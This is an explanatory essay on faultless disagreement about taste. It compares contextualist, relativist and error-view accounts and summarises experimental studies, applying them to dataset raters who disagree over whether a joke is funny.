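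| Question | What a rater who answers yes means | Can a yes and a no both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Do you find this funny? | It amuses me | Yes |
| Would most readers find this funny? | It would amuse more than half of the readers | No, if both raters have the same readers in mind |
| Is this funny? | Philosophers disagree | Error view: no. Contextualism: yes, if each rater uses a personal standard. Relativism: yes, although the answers contradict each other |

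An answer to "Do you find this funny?" describes only the rater's own reaction, like Zakkou's "I like liquorice". One rater's yes is therefore compatible with another's no. Raters can still answer wrongly, for instance by claiming to enjoy a joke they didn't understand, but a six-to-four split is not evidence that any of them did.

"Would most readers find this funny?" is more like "Does Merkel like liquorice?" A rater who hates puns can correctly answer yes if she thinks most readers love them. If two raters give different answers about the same readers, one of them is wrong, however carefully they thought about it, and even the majority of raters may be wrong. But whoever writes the question has to specify which readers. If one rater is thinking of ten-year-olds and another of subscribers to a political magazine, both may be right.

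Raters can take "Is this funny?" to ask either whether a joke amuses them or whether it would amuse most readers. Suppose two raters are both bored by a joke and both expect most readers to enjoy it. One answers for herself and says no, while the other answers for most readers and says yes. They give opposite labels even though they agree about the joke.

A dataset builder can avoid this problem by asking "Do you find this funny?", and can test how many of the conflicts disappear with the new wording. If the personal version of contextualism is correct, the change loses nothing, because raters who answered "Is this funny?" for themselves were already reporting only their own reactions. If MacFarlane is right, those raters were contradicting each other about the joke, and the new question no longer asks for the judgement they disagreed on. Relativists think the builder can keep the original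 question and treat yes and no as contradictory answers that may both be correct.

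## Can two raters contradict each other and both be correct?

Relativists about taste say that two raters can contradict each other and both be correct. Like defenders of the error view, they think a rater who answers yes to "Is this joke funny?" contradicts a rater who answers no, because one accepts exactly what the other rejects. Relativists and defenders of the error view disagree about what makes an answer true.

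Philosophers commonly treat a proposition as true or false at a possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been. The proposition that Mars has two moons is true at the actual world and false at a world where Mars has three. Some philosophers also add times, so the proposition that Joe is sitting can be true at 2 p.m. and false at 3 p.m. MacFarlane explains that relativists add a standard of taste. A claim of taste is then true or false only at a pair ⟨w, s⟩, where w is a world and s is a standard.

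Let w be the actual world, s_A the standard of rater A, who loves puns, and s_B the standard of rater B, who can't stand them. If the joke is a good pun, then:

- "This joke is funny" is true at ⟨w, s_A⟩.
- "This joke is funny" is false at ⟨w, s_B⟩.

The two raters live in the same world and may agree about every word of the joke. A contextualist holds that each rater's standard is part of what that rater says, so the two make different claims. A relativist holds that both are responding to the same claim, which contains no standard, and that a standard is needed only when someone asks whether the claim is true.

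### A new rule about mistakes

Kölbel uses this idea to block his own proof that no disagreement is faultless. One premise of the proof was that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. He considers exempting matters of taste from this rule, but then it would never be a mistake to believe that sardines are tasty when they aren't, and people do try to avoid false beliefs about what is tasty. So he keeps a rule for everyone but makes it relative to the believer:

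A person makes a mistake in believing something if it isn't true in that person's own perspective.

A perspective assigns a truth value to every proposition, and each person has the one that is appropriate for them. On the supposition that the joke is funny, the proof moved from line 4, that B's belief isn't true, to line 5, that B has made a mistake. Under the new rule, line 5 follows only if B's belief is untrue in B's own perspective, which line 4 doesn't establish. On the opposite supposition, line 8, that A has made a mistake, fails for the same reason. The other premise can stay, since within any one perspective the proposition that the joke is funny is still true if and only if the joke is funny.

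Raters can still make mistakes under this rule, because people don't choose their perspectives. Kölbel suggests that someone who reacts to anchovies with, say, disgust can't have a perspective in which they are tasty. Similarly, a rater who loves puns but misses the one in a joke may answer no even though the joke is funny by her own standard. Someone could show her that she made a mistake. If two raters disagree but share a perspective, the earlier proof still applies, and one of them is wrong.

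Kölbel also has to explain why nobody can use the new rule to excuse a miscount, so he distinguishes between discretionary and non-discretionary propositions. If one person correctly believes that there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody else can correctly believe that there aren't, so that claim is non-discretionary. "Chocolate ice cream is delicious" is discretionary, since one person can correctly believe it while another correctly denies it. People learn the difference as they learn to talk, from which claims their teachers correct and which ones their teachers accept.

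Believing that sardines are tasty has consequences, such as wanting to eat them, and whether those consequences suit a person depends on that person's constitution. So he thinks some propositions have to be discretionary, and he says it would be "crazy" to require everybody to agree about such things. Under the rules for forming beliefs, however, two people can't have perspectives that differ over the number of chairs.

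Judging whether a joke is funny looks discretionary, unlike identifying who is speaking in a video. It is less clear whether judging something "offensive" or "toxic" is discretionary. Kölbel accepts that people can be unsure of the rules for a concept, and that they may sometimes be negotiating what the rules should be. So a dataset builder can use his theory to work out what follows if a question is discretionary, but not to decide whether a particular question is.

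### Whose standard counts?

MacFarlane thinks this isn't yet enough to make A and B disagree. Suppose one person says at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting and another denies it at 3 p.m. If propositions can change their truth value over time, the second person has rejected the same proposition the first accepted. But they don't disagree, because one was talking about Joe's position at two and the other about his position at three. Similarly, if we judge A's yes by A's standard and B's no by B's standard, the two raters don't seem to disagree.

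We therefore need to decide whose standard determines whether a claim is accurate. There are two main options:

- **The maker's standard.** A claim is accurate if it is true by the standard of the person who made it.
- **The assessor's standard.** A claim is accurate, as assessed by a particular person, if it is true by that person's standard.

Kinzel and Kusch (2018), in *De-idealizing Disagreement, Rethinking Relativism*, call the first view author relativism and attribute it to Kölbel. They call the second, MacFarlane's view, assessor relativism. MacFarlane doesn't think the first view deserves the name "relativism". He calls it "nonindexical contextualism" because, on that view, each claim is accurate or inaccurate once and for all, whoever is considering it.

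Pop (2013) points out in *Making Sense of Faultless Disagreement* that the first view also has an odd result. Rater B has to say both that A's claim is false, since the joke isn't funny by B's standard, and that A spoke truly in making it. On the second view, B can simply say that A's answer is inaccurate, and A will say the same about B's. A third person will side with one or the other, depending on her own sense of humour, but she can't count both answers as accurate, because no claim is both true and false by a single standard.

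MacFarlane calls the situation of the person evaluating a claim the "context of assessment", as opposed to the situation of the person who made it. He also distinguishes two grades of disagreement, outlined in MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*. In the weaker grade, neither person could accept what the other believes without changing their own mind. Kölbel's raters disagree in this way. In the stronger grade, the accuracy of one claim precludes the accuracy of the other. Only the assessor's standard lets both raters agree that at most one of their answers is accurate while disagreeing about which one.

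People who disagree about the age of the earth have an even sharper conflict, because if one person's claim is accurate from his perspective, the other's can't be accurate even from hers. MacFarlane accepts that disputes about taste don't conflict this strongly. He says people settle a dispute about the age of the earth by finding new facts, but settle disputes about taste by cultivating their tastes.

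### The child who liked fish sticks

The difference between the two kinds of relativism may seem too fine to matter in practice. MacFarlane ties it to two norms:

- **Assertion.** People ought to assert only what is accurate as assessed from their present context.
- **Retraction.** People ought to take back any earlier assertion that is not accurate as assessed from their present context.

When someone makes a claim, they are also its assessor, so the first norm can't distinguish the two views. The second norm can, because the speaker's tastes may change later. MacFarlane called fish sticks delicious at ten but no longer does. He used this change of mind to argue against contextualists, and it also shows how his view differs from Kölbel's.

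On both views, the ten-year-old was right to say that fish sticks were delicious, since they were delicious by his standard at the time. If we judge claims by their maker's standard, his claim is still accurate today. As an adult, he may call what he used to believe false, but he has no duty to retract the claim. If we judge claims by the assessor's standard, the claim is inaccurate as he now assesses it, and he ought to retract it.

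Under the retraction norm, A must withdraw her "yes" only if her own sense of humour changes so that the joke is no longer funny by her standard. She needn't withdraw it just because B finds it inaccurate.

A rater might label a thousand jokes and look at them again five years later, when she no longer likes puns. If Kölbel is right, her old labels are still correct as long as they fitted her standard when she gave them, whereas if MacFarlane is right, she ought to withdraw the ones she would now reject. The philosopher Markus Kneer has run experiments on whether people accept that they have such a duty.

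### What may a third person say?

Take one of the six raters who said yes to the joke and one of the four who said no. Assume both understood it and answered sincerely, each by their own sense of humour.

| View | Do they contradict each other? | Is either at fault? | What may a third person say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error view | Yes | Yes, one of them holds a false belief, even if he was careful | "One of them is wrong" |
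| Contextualism, with personal standards | No, they make claims about different standards | No | "Both are right, each about their own standard" |
| Kölbel | Yes, one believes what the other rejects | No | "Neither has made a mistake", although she can share only one of their beliefs |
| MacFarlane | Yes, and their answers can't both be accurate | Neither broke the norm for assertion, but every assessor will find one of the answers inaccurate | "Both were entitled to their answers", but not "Both answers are accurate" |

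Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity*, thinks the last row will disappoint many people drawn to relativism. In his example, Tim says stewed rhubarb is delicious and Paul says it isn't. An onlooker may want to say that neither is making any mistake. She can say this if she judges each claim by the taste of the man who made it, but not if she has to judge both by her own. Wright suggests that judging each claim by its speaker's taste comes closer to the everyday idea of relativism, on which there is "your truth" and "my truth".

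In *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, Moruzzi tests whether the onlooker could avoid the problem by being neutral. Ann says a cappuccino tastes good, and Mary says it's horrible. Linda overhears them and thinks both are correct and have good grounds. It then seems natural for her to say that Ann knows it tastes good and Mary knows it doesn't. But people can know only what is true, so Linda would be contradicting herself. Moruzzi doesn't think this refutes relativism, because a relativist can deny that Linda has any neutral standpoint from which to judge.

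Pop argues that if everyone who has a view about a cappuccino finds one of two conflicting verdicts true and the other false, only an uncommitted person could have evidence that both are correct. But that person may just be a poor judge. Someone who knows nothing about Indian classical music may find two verdicts on a concert equally good because she can't hear what separates them. A realist could say the same about anyone who claims to be neutral about a joke. Pop concludes that relativists can't base their theory only on how people talk and also need an argument against realism.

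### Does MacFarlane lose the equality of the two sides?

In their 2020 book *Relativism*, Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva argue that if raters A and B contradict each other and B has to assess A's answer by his own standard, he must call it wrong, and his standard overrides the one A was using. They think relativism about taste was attractive because it let each side recognise the other as equally right, which B then cannot do. They add that two rational people who understood that they had different standards would declare a draw and stop arguing.

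MacFarlane answers that people can stop arguing and still disagree. He has given up discussing human-caused climate change with a neighbour who supports Donald Trump, but they still hold opposite views about it. Similarly, B may see no point in discussing the joke further and still think A is wrong about it.

MacFarlane replies to the charge about equality that an answer can be correct in two ways. It can be correct in the sense that the rater was entitled to give it, and everyone can agree that both raters' answers are correct in this sense, whatever they think of the joke. It can also be correct in the sense of being accurate, which depends on who is assessing it. B can't regard A's yes as accurate while he finds the joke unfunny, but he can call it inaccurate and still say that it is accurate as assessed by A. MacFarlane argues that a more demanding kind of equality would be incompatible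 with disagreement, because disagreeing with people involves thinking that they got something wrong.

His reply seems to deal with the claim that he has no room for equality of any sort, but the equality he keeps is rather modest. B can tell A that she was entitled to say yes, but he can't tell her that her answer is as accurate as his. Kinzel and Kusch report that Wright thinks our ordinary idea of these disputes includes a condition he calls parity, which requires that even the participants should be able to see and accept that neither side is at fault. MacFarlane's raters meet this condition if "fault" means breaking the norms for assertion, but not if it means giving an inaccurate answer. Kölbel's raters meet it more easily, because B can think that A's belief is exactly as free of error as his own. But they have the weaker grade of disagreement, so a relativist who wants more equality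 has to accept less disagreement.

### Would anything people say show that truth is relative?

Wright's main challenge to MacFarlane is to say what ordinary speakers could do that would be evidence that the truth of their claims depends on the assessor. They use the plain word "true" and have no special term for "true as assessed by me". MacFarlane answers that speakers retract claims when their standards change.

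But people retract all sorts of claims. Wright imagines walkers on a misty Scottish ridge who see a peak ahead. One says, "That could be the summit." Later she checks a map, finds that the summit wasn't visible from where they were standing, and says she was wrong. Wright thinks a contextualist may be able to explain this retraction, since the map has undermined her original grounds.

Wright says that to show a case of relative truth, the speaker would have to take back the claim without suggesting that her original grounds had been misleading, and he doesn't see how ordinary talk could make this clear. If an adult says, "I was wrong about fish sticks," a realist will take him at his word and conclude that he had a false belief as a child. So retractions favour MacFarlane over the realist only if we have already ruled out realism for some other reason.

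Wright also thinks there is a simpler explanation, which he calls minimalism. It describes when people call something delicious and what makes them take it back, without using any special kind of truth. Someone who enjoys a pâté can say either "I like this pâté" or "This pâté is delicious." She may withdraw the second claim if she learns that she is still feeling the effects of a dental anaesthetic, that nobody else likes it, or how the farmer treated the geese. None of these would normally make her deny that she had liked it. According to Wright, people have the word "delicious" because they are interested in reactions that are stable, shareable, and morally acceptable.

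The same pattern would fit "funny". A rater might withdraw a yes because she was giddy from lack of sleep, because nobody else laughed, or because she found out that the accident in the joke really happened. Wright asks what is left for relative truth to explain once we have described this pattern and explained its purpose. A relativist could point to people whose tastes have changed although they have learned nothing new, as may be true of the adult and the fish sticks. If such people take back their old claims and insist that nothing had misled them, that would fit MacFarlane's view better than the realist's. It might still fit Wright's, since he could add a change of taste to his list of reasons for withdrawing a claim.

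### Why argue about a joke at all?

In MacFarlane's 2006 account of assertion, which borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandom, people who assert something commit themselves to defending it against legitimate challenges and to withdrawing it if they can't. If the claim is about taste, B may challenge A's yes when he has good grounds for thinking it is inaccurate by his standard, and A meets the challenge if she shows that it is accurate by hers. They can go on like this until, as MacFarlane says, "the game gets boring", because each judges that they have won.

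He thinks the game has a purpose. If people had no word like "funny" and could only say "That joke was amusing to me", there would be far less controversy. But controversy is uncomfortable, so it pushes people to bring their senses of humour closer together. This is useful because we want others to appreciate our jokes and to tell jokes we appreciate.

Moruzzi finds this unconvincing. Mary may say, "But don't you feel how it is bitter?" and Ann, who likes her coffee bitter, may answer, "Exactly!" They then have nothing left to say. If a challenge can succeed only when the other person's taste changes, it is unclear why they challenge each other. MacFarlane's answer is that people just find controversy uncomfortable, but Moruzzi doesn't think this solves the problem. It is a psychological explanation, and relativists had promised to explain these disputes as exchanges of reasons.

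Worse, he argues, relativism would undermine the disputes of anyone who believed it. Suppose Linda persuades Ann and Mary that relativism is true. They now know that neither can meet the other's challenge, so it is rational for them to keep quiet. And if having a belief involves being ready to defend it against challenges, they should stop having opinions about the cappuccino. So relativists can make sense of disputes about taste only if the people involved don't know that relativism is true. Moruzzi points out that contextualists have a similar problem, which relativists were supposed to avoid.

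The first part of this objection assumes that Ann and Mary run out of reasons almost at once, but MacFarlane thinks people can often change each other's tastes by pointing out features and drawing analogies. Kinzel and Kusch make a related complaint that philosophers on all sides of the debate treat judgements of taste as "brute", meaning that no rule or evidence supports them, nothing can correct them, and they have no bearing on one another. They think this is far too idealised. A rater who didn't laugh at a joke may well see more in it after someone explains what it parodies. Moruzzi can reply that some people still disagree after years of drinking cappuccino, and that his question still applies to them.

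The second part of the objection seems weaker. Ann and Mary might stop arguing and still disagree, as MacFarlane and his neighbour do. The two norms he states in 2021 require Ann to say only what is accurate from her own context and to retract it if her taste changes. She can follow both without convincing Mary, because neither requires her to defend a claim against people with different tastes. The objection also has less force for raters, who typically answer a question once, on their own, and never face a challenge. It matters more when a dataset builder gets raters together to settle their differences. Relativists at such a meeting would have good reason to check whether somebody missed the pun, but after that they could only try to change each other's sense of humour.

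### Does faultlessness call for tolerance?

Pop defends something close to the view that we should treat two raters' answers equally if neither rater is at fault. Tolerance, in Pop's sense, means not interfering with something one disagrees with, for example by not denouncing another person's judgement as mistaken. Suppose Jane and John agree about a wine's flavours, sweetness and acidity, but Jane finds it delicious and John, who isn't fond of white wine, doesn't. Pop argues that because Jane has no accepted method for showing that John ought to enjoy the wine more, she isn't justified in denouncing his verdict as mistaken. If she recognises this but still believes she is justified, her beliefs are inconsistent.

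Most defences of tolerance rest on a value such as personal autonomy, and people who don't share that value can ignore them. Pop's argument rests only on consistency, so it is meant to apply to everyone. Jane can go on disagreeing with John as someone who cares about wine, while holding back as someone who cares whether her beliefs are justified. The argument doesn't protect every opinion, since a trained sommelier may correct a novice when she can point to properties of the wine that he missed.

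This argument depends on the lack of a method for settling the dispute, not on relative truth. Pop prefers a form of expressivism to relativism, and a realist who thinks one of the two raters is wrong about the joke, but that nobody can find out which, could accept the argument too.

Relativism alone doesn't lead to tolerance. On MacFarlane's view, B counts A's yes as inaccurate, and he could consistently add that developers should ignore people with A's sense of humour. He must grant that A was entitled to her answer, but MacFarlane's norms cover what people should assert and retract, not how they should treat each other. Even on Kölbel's view, B could agree that A has made no mistake and still not care what she thinks.

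We need another premise to get from faultlessness to equal treatment. One possibility, which is roughly Pop's premise, is that people shouldn't dismiss a view they can't show to be wrong. Another is that everyone who has to live with a comment filter should have an equal say in it. The second premise is a moral claim, and Kölbel counts moral value among the possible subjects of faultless disagreement. If he is right, some people may be able to reject that premise without making a mistake.

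An extreme case shows why we shouldn't take the premise for granted. Pop imagines a villain who knows all the relevant facts, has perfectly consistent values, and believes that torturing people for fun is permissible. Pop is inclined to accept that the villain is free from fault, but doubts that such far-fetched cases are a good test of a theory. Hardly anyone would conclude that we should let him torture people. In a more realistic case, a rater who sees nothing wrong with a racist joke may have answered correctly by his own standard, but a company could still have good reasons not to train its filter on his label.

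Tolerance also does not settle some decisions. Pop gives the example of a government that must decide whether national health insurance will pay for abortions. Its citizens may refrain from calling each other mistaken, but the government still has to take a side. Similarly, a developer who trains one filter for everybody can decline to say that any of the ten raters was wrong about the joke, but the filter will either let it through or block it.

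## What do people say about disagreements over taste?

Philosophers of taste often appeal to what ordinary people say. Kölbel claims that people don't assume anyone is wrong about sardines, MacFarlane claims that they take back old opinions about fish sticks, and many realists claim that people argue about beauty as if there were a right answer. Several groups of philosophers and linguists have checked such claims by asking people. They asked mostly about beauty, food and drink, so their results may not apply to jokes.

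### Is only one side right about beauty?

In 2012 Cova and Pain, in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, tested the claim that common sense is realist about beauty. They gave 30 people in Paris, whose average age was 22, fifteen short scenes in which two friends from different cultures disagree. In one scene, Agathe and Ulrich hear a nightingale. Agathe calls its singing beautiful, and Ulrich says that it definitely isn't. The participants chose between four descriptions of the situation:

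- one of them is right and the other is not;
- both are right;
- both are wrong;
- neither is right or wrong, because it makes no sense to speak of correctness here and everyone is entitled to an opinion.

Only the first answer fits the error view. Cova and Pain took the second and third as signs of relativism, in a loose sense that includes contextualism, and the last as a sign of expressivism.

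Most participants chose the first answer when the friends disagreed about a fact, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*. They chose it far less often for beauty, about as rarely as for the taste of Brussels sprouts. Another 30 people gave similar answers about ugliness. Cova and Pain then asked 20 people to think of a work of art they found beautiful and imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only two said that one side was right and the other wrong.

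These were small groups from one city. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, put a similar question to 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. They answered as follows:

| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| One is correct and the other is not | 7% |
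| Both are correct | 41% |
| Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness | 52% |

The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more in which other answer people chose. In East Asia 54% said that both people were correct, while in South America about 69% said that neither was. Cova and colleagues conclude that common sense doesn't support realism about beauty or any one rival view.

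The participants also tried three arithmetic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of those who got none right, 10.9% said that only one side in a disagreement about beauty was correct, compared with 4.8% of those who got all three right. So it is hard to argue that people reject realism only because they haven't stopped to think.

The 7% figure is a problem for MacFarlane as well as for realists. On his view, people who find a painting beautiful should call the other person's claim inaccurate, which would put them in the first group. He could reply that the participants took "correct" to mean only that someone was entitled to their opinion.

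Cova and colleagues ran a follow-up that partly answers this reply. They asked 214 Americans about a disagreement over either whether a painting is beautiful or whether a distant tower is round. For the tower, 70.2% said that one person was correct and the other wasn't, compared with 13% for the painting. When participants were asked instead whether one person had said something true and the other something false, the figures were 64.9% and 12%. So people don't seem to become realists about beauty when the question is about truth.

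Nearly 30% of people didn't say that one side was right even about the shape of the tower, so some of those who rejected the realist answer about beauty may also have misunderstood the question.

The wording of the disagreement also matters. In the main study, the other person said only that he didn't *find* the thing beautiful, which could be true even if it was beautiful. Cova and colleagues gave another 103 people a blunter version, in which one person says "This painting is beautiful" and the other replies "No". This time 23.3% said that only one of them was correct, which is still a minority but well above 13%. "Do you find this funny?" and "Is this funny?" differ in the same way, so raters may treat them as different questions.

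### Different questions, different answers

In these surveys, a person who thinks that beauty differs from the shape of a tower, but isn't sure how, can only express the difference by rejecting the first answer. The researchers then count that person as rejecting realism. *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* (Andow, 2021) tried other formats to see whether people's opinions are really so one-sided.

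In his first study, 142 people from Britain and the United States read about two people from very different cultures who disagree about whether an object is beautiful. When participants had to choose one of Cova and Pain's four answers, only one said that one side was right and the other wasn't. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, the claim that the object really is either beautiful or not, whatever the two people think. 17% agreed, 14% chose the midpoint and 69% disagreed. The first format therefore suggests that 99% of participants reject realism, compared with 69% for the second.

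Andow also went back to the data from an earlier study of his, about Van Gogh's sunflower paintings. Some participants had rated each possible answer separately, and 48% of them agreed with at least one answer that implied one side was wrong.

Next he asked 136 people six yes-or-no questions about whether anyone can be mistaken about beauty, such as whether a painting can seem more beautiful than it really is. On average they said yes to 4.63 of the six. They said yes slightly more often to similar questions about whether a roller coaster is fun (4.78) and whether a meal contains meat (5.03). If people thought that judgements of beauty can't be correct or incorrect, as the most popular answer in the earlier surveys implies, they should have said no.

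To rule out mistakes caused by poor light or bad eyesight, Andow described a man called John who looks at a car in perfect conditions, with good eyesight and very predictable tastes. People still said John could be wrong about whether the car was beautiful, agreeing on average with 6.71 of eight questions.

These answers favour views that allow for mistakes, such as contextualism and relativism, over simple forms of expressivism. They also fit Kölbel's claim that people can be wrong by their own standards. But the answers aren't entirely consistent. In one version of the study, most people agreed that a painting can seem beautiful when it is in fact ugly, but fewer than half agreed that someone can make an incorrect judgement about whether it is beautiful.

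People moved closer to realism only in an odd case, in which John finds a car ugly, closes his eyes for one second, and then finds it beautiful, although nothing about the car or his eyesight has changed. Of 61 participants, 41% agreed that the car really is either beautiful or not, and 46% disagreed. Andow suggests that some people may think whether a judgement is correct depends on the very specific circumstances in which someone makes it, including the exact moment. The sample is small for such a conclusion, and he admits that the result might be due to asking about a car instead of an unnamed object. He thinks his results give realists very little support.

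### Do people act on what they say?

Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, object that all of these surveys test the wrong thing. Philosophers have long known that people *say* there is no disputing about taste. They were puzzled that the same people argue about films, defer to critics and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues compare this with racial bias. Many employers sincerely say that they aren't racist but pass over applicants with names like Jamal or Lakisha. Surveying these employers' opinions wouldn't show that they treat applicants equally, and surveying people about beauty doesn't show that they treat all opinions about beauty as equally good.

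Pietroiusti, in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, replies that Contesi and colleagues misread some of the philosophers they quote. Those philosophers say that people behave as if beauty were objective, but people could do so because they consciously believe it is, in which case a survey should detect the belief. If he is right, the surveys do count against what some realists have claimed. But he offers no new evidence about how people behave, so Contesi and colleagues may still be right that people's behaviour does not match their opinions.

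The behaviour also may not support realism. Cova and Pain point out that explaining a pun to friends who missed it may make them find it funny, whether or not there is any fact about how funny it is. People may also argue because they want to share a pleasure. So to test Contesi and colleagues' suggestion, researchers would have to find out whether people still treat someone as mistaken after that person has understood everything there is to understand.

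### Chocolate, blue cheese and wine experts

Many philosophers and linguists explain faultless disagreement by a special feature of the meaning of words like "tasty", such as a hidden reference to the speaker or a need for a standard of taste. *Arguing with experts* (Kaiser and Rudin, 2021) reports evidence that some disputes seem more faultless than others even when they use the same word. The word's meaning alone shouldn't produce that difference.

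In a 2020 study, the two linguists asked people in the United States about disputes in which one person says that a food is delicious and another says that it isn't. Some of the foods were widely liked, such as chocolate, doughnuts and pizza, while others were divisive, such as blue cheese and anchovies. Participants were more willing to say that both people could be right about the divisive foods, and more inclined to say that one person was wrong about the widely liked ones. The word "delicious" was used in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

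In an unpublished replication, Kaiser and Rudin also recorded what each participant thought of the foods. These opinions had some effect, but disputes about divisive foods still seemed more faultless to participants, whether or not they shared the usual opinion of a food.

In the 2021 study, they tested whether people defer to good judges, as Hume thought we should. In some of the dialogues, two experts disagreed about a wine, a beer, a painting or a film. In others, an expert disagreed with someone who had no expertise. For example, Andy, who knows nothing about wine, says that a wine is tasty, and a wine expert says that it isn't. The 84 participants rated each dispute from 1 ("One of the two people is wrong") to 6 ("Both people can be right"). Afterwards they said, for each topic, whether experts' opinions are more valid than other people's.

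In all four subjects, most participants said everyone's opinion is equally valid. More participants favoured experts on wine and art than on beer and films. Those who favoured experts also gave lower ratings to disputes about wine and art, meaning they were more inclined to think someone was wrong. The same tendency appeared for beer and films but was too weak to be statistically significant.

The speakers' expertise made a clear difference only for wine, and mainly to participants who thought that wine experts' opinions count for more. These participants were more inclined to find fault when an expert contradicted a novice than when two experts contradicted each other. For art, participants who favoured experts found both kinds of dispute about equally faulty. Kaiser and Rudin suggest that wine may be different because people are used to seeing it scored and ranked.

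These results give Hume only limited support. Some people defer to experts on some subjects, but most participants didn't think expertise makes an opinion more valid, even about wine.

The results are a bigger problem for anyone who thinks faultlessness comes from the word alone. Kaiser and Rudin used the same adjectives for wine as for beer, and the same ones for paintings as for films, but the ratings varied with the subject, the speakers and the rater. A theory of what "tasty" means doesn't include any of these factors, so it can't explain the ratings by itself. Kaiser and Rudin think this makes theories that give such words no special meaning more attractive.

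Contextualists and relativists can still explain some of the variation by adding assumptions about people. A contextualist could say that when a food is popular, participants take "delicious" to mean delicious to most people, so anyone who denies that chocolate is delicious says something false. A relativist could say that participants expect almost everyone's standard to favour chocolate, and so suspect that the dissenter is mistaken about his own taste. If either explanation is right, we can't tell from the word "funny" alone whether a dispute about a joke is faultless. If people treat jokes like food, they will be more likely to find fault with one rater who dislikes a joke that everyone else loves than with four who dislike a joke that six enjoy.

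### Do people take back old opinions?

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, tested MacFarlane's norm that people ought to take back claims of taste they now find inaccurate. He adapted a story from MacFarlane in which five-year-old John tells his sister Sally that fish sticks are delicious, but twenty years later no longer likes them. Some participants read that Sally then tells John that what he said at five was false, while others read that she tells him he is required to take it back. Both groups rated their agreement with Sally from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

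If MacFarlane is right, the average rating should be clearly above the midpoint of 4 for both of Sally's remarks. It was 2.24 for the remark that John's claim was false and 2.77 for the remark that he must take it back. A similar story about whether building sandcastles is fun produced averages of 2.21 and 2.34. Kneer recruited 241 people for the two stories and excluded those who were inattentive, answered too quickly or weren't native English speakers, which left 164.

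People may think that nobody has to answer for a remark made at the age of five, so Kneer wrote another story in which Ben calls salmon delicious at a restaurant and stops liking it within a few weeks. The 87 participants whose answers he kept disagreed about as strongly as before that Ben's remark was false (average 2.41) and that he had to take it back (average 2.51).

In a third experiment, with 297 participants after exclusions, he added two cases for comparison. In one, the speaker liked the thing at the time and still does. In the other, the speaker called it delicious or fun but never liked it. Averaged over the fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon, the results were:

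| Speaker's taste | Agreement that the claim was false | Agreement that the speaker must take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then and likes it now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then but not now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Never liked it | 5.96 | 4.25 |

On MacFarlane's view, the claim is inaccurate by the speaker's present standard in both the second and third rows, so people should treat the two cases alike. But the second row is much closer to the first. Contextualists would expect this, since on their view someone who liked fish sticks when they made the claim spoke truly, even if their taste later changed.

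Kölbel also denies that the adult has a duty to retract, so the results in the last column fit his view too. Those in the middle column fit less well, because he allows the adult to say that his childhood belief is false. Kölbel could answer that the participants took "what you said was false" to mean that the child had made a mistake, which on Kölbel's view the child hadn't.

The 4.25 in the last row is surprising because it means people were neutral on average about whether a speaker had to take back a claim that was false by any standard. Kneer concludes that there is no general norm of retraction for assertions. But people may also have been neutral because "required to take back" sounds too severe for a remark about fish sticks. If so, the question about retraction is a rather poor test of MacFarlane's norm, and the bigger problem for MacFarlane is that people don't think the old claim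 was false.

Other research suggests that it matters how strongly the question is worded. In *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, Kneer (2022) discusses an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin about the word "might". Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then George learns that Joe is in Berkeley. People didn't think that what Sally said was false, but they did think it would be appropriate for her to take it back. When Kneer repeated the experiment and asked whether she was *required* to take it back, people disagreed that she was. So people may find it acceptable to withdraw an old opinion without thinking that anyone has to.

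Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou got results that are less favourable to contextualism. They asked participants to imagine trying a new bubblegum called Yumble, disliking it, and telling a friend that it isn't tasty. A few weeks later the participants have come to like it, and the friend reminds them of what they said. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give each of two replies:

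- "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty."
- "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty."

The first reply fits MacFarlane's view and the second fits contextualism. On average, participants rated both near the middle of the scale. In another version of the story, the participants liked Yumble at first and then stopped liking it. The direction of the change had a small but statistically significant effect on how participants rated the two replies.

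Neither theory, in its simple form, predicts this effect. A contextualist should expect people to call the old claim true whichever way their taste has changed, and MacFarlane should expect them to call it false. Dinges and Zakkou respond with a "hybrid" relativism that lets people understand a claim of taste in either a relativist or a contextualist way. Bob Beddor and Andy Egan defend a similarly flexible relativism about "might", in which the standpoint that matters depends on the question under discussion. Kneer worries that a theory with enough of these adjustments could fit any result. He also suspects that the wording of the contextualist reply put people off, which is plausible, since "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds like a contradiction. He reports that three new experiments with different wording support contextualism.

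If the direction of a change in taste matters for jokes too, a rater who has come to love puns may view her old labels differently from a rater who has grown tired of puns. A researcher who asks raters to review their past labels should therefore record which way each rater's taste has changed.

### What raters mean and whether they are right

Kneer argues that surveys are a good way to test norms of language because those norms depend on what speakers do. Unlike a law or a moral rule, which might still hold if everybody broke it, a rule of English wouldn't exist if no English speaker followed it. The meaning of a word depends on speakers in the same way, so if nearly all of them use "funny" so that a change of taste doesn't make an old claim false, that is strong evidence about what "funny" means.

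After a rating task, dataset builders could tell each rater that somebody else gave the opposite answer and ask whether one of the two must be wrong. If most raters say that both can be right, they probably weren't treating the question as one with a single correct answer. If many say that one must be wrong, some may have been predicting what most readers would enjoy, or applying a standard they thought everyone shared. The builders should ask in more than one format, since Andow's participants gave very different answers to different formats. They also can't tell from the answer "both are right" whether the raters are contextualists or relativists.

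Raters' opinions about their disagreement can't show whether any of them is mistaken. Almost a third of the people who read about the tower didn't say that one side was right, but the tower still can't be both round and not round. Cova and colleagues accept that their results don't disprove realism about beauty. They think only that realists can no longer claim that common sense is on their side. A realist can still say that most people have a false theory of beauty, but she then has to explain why they do.

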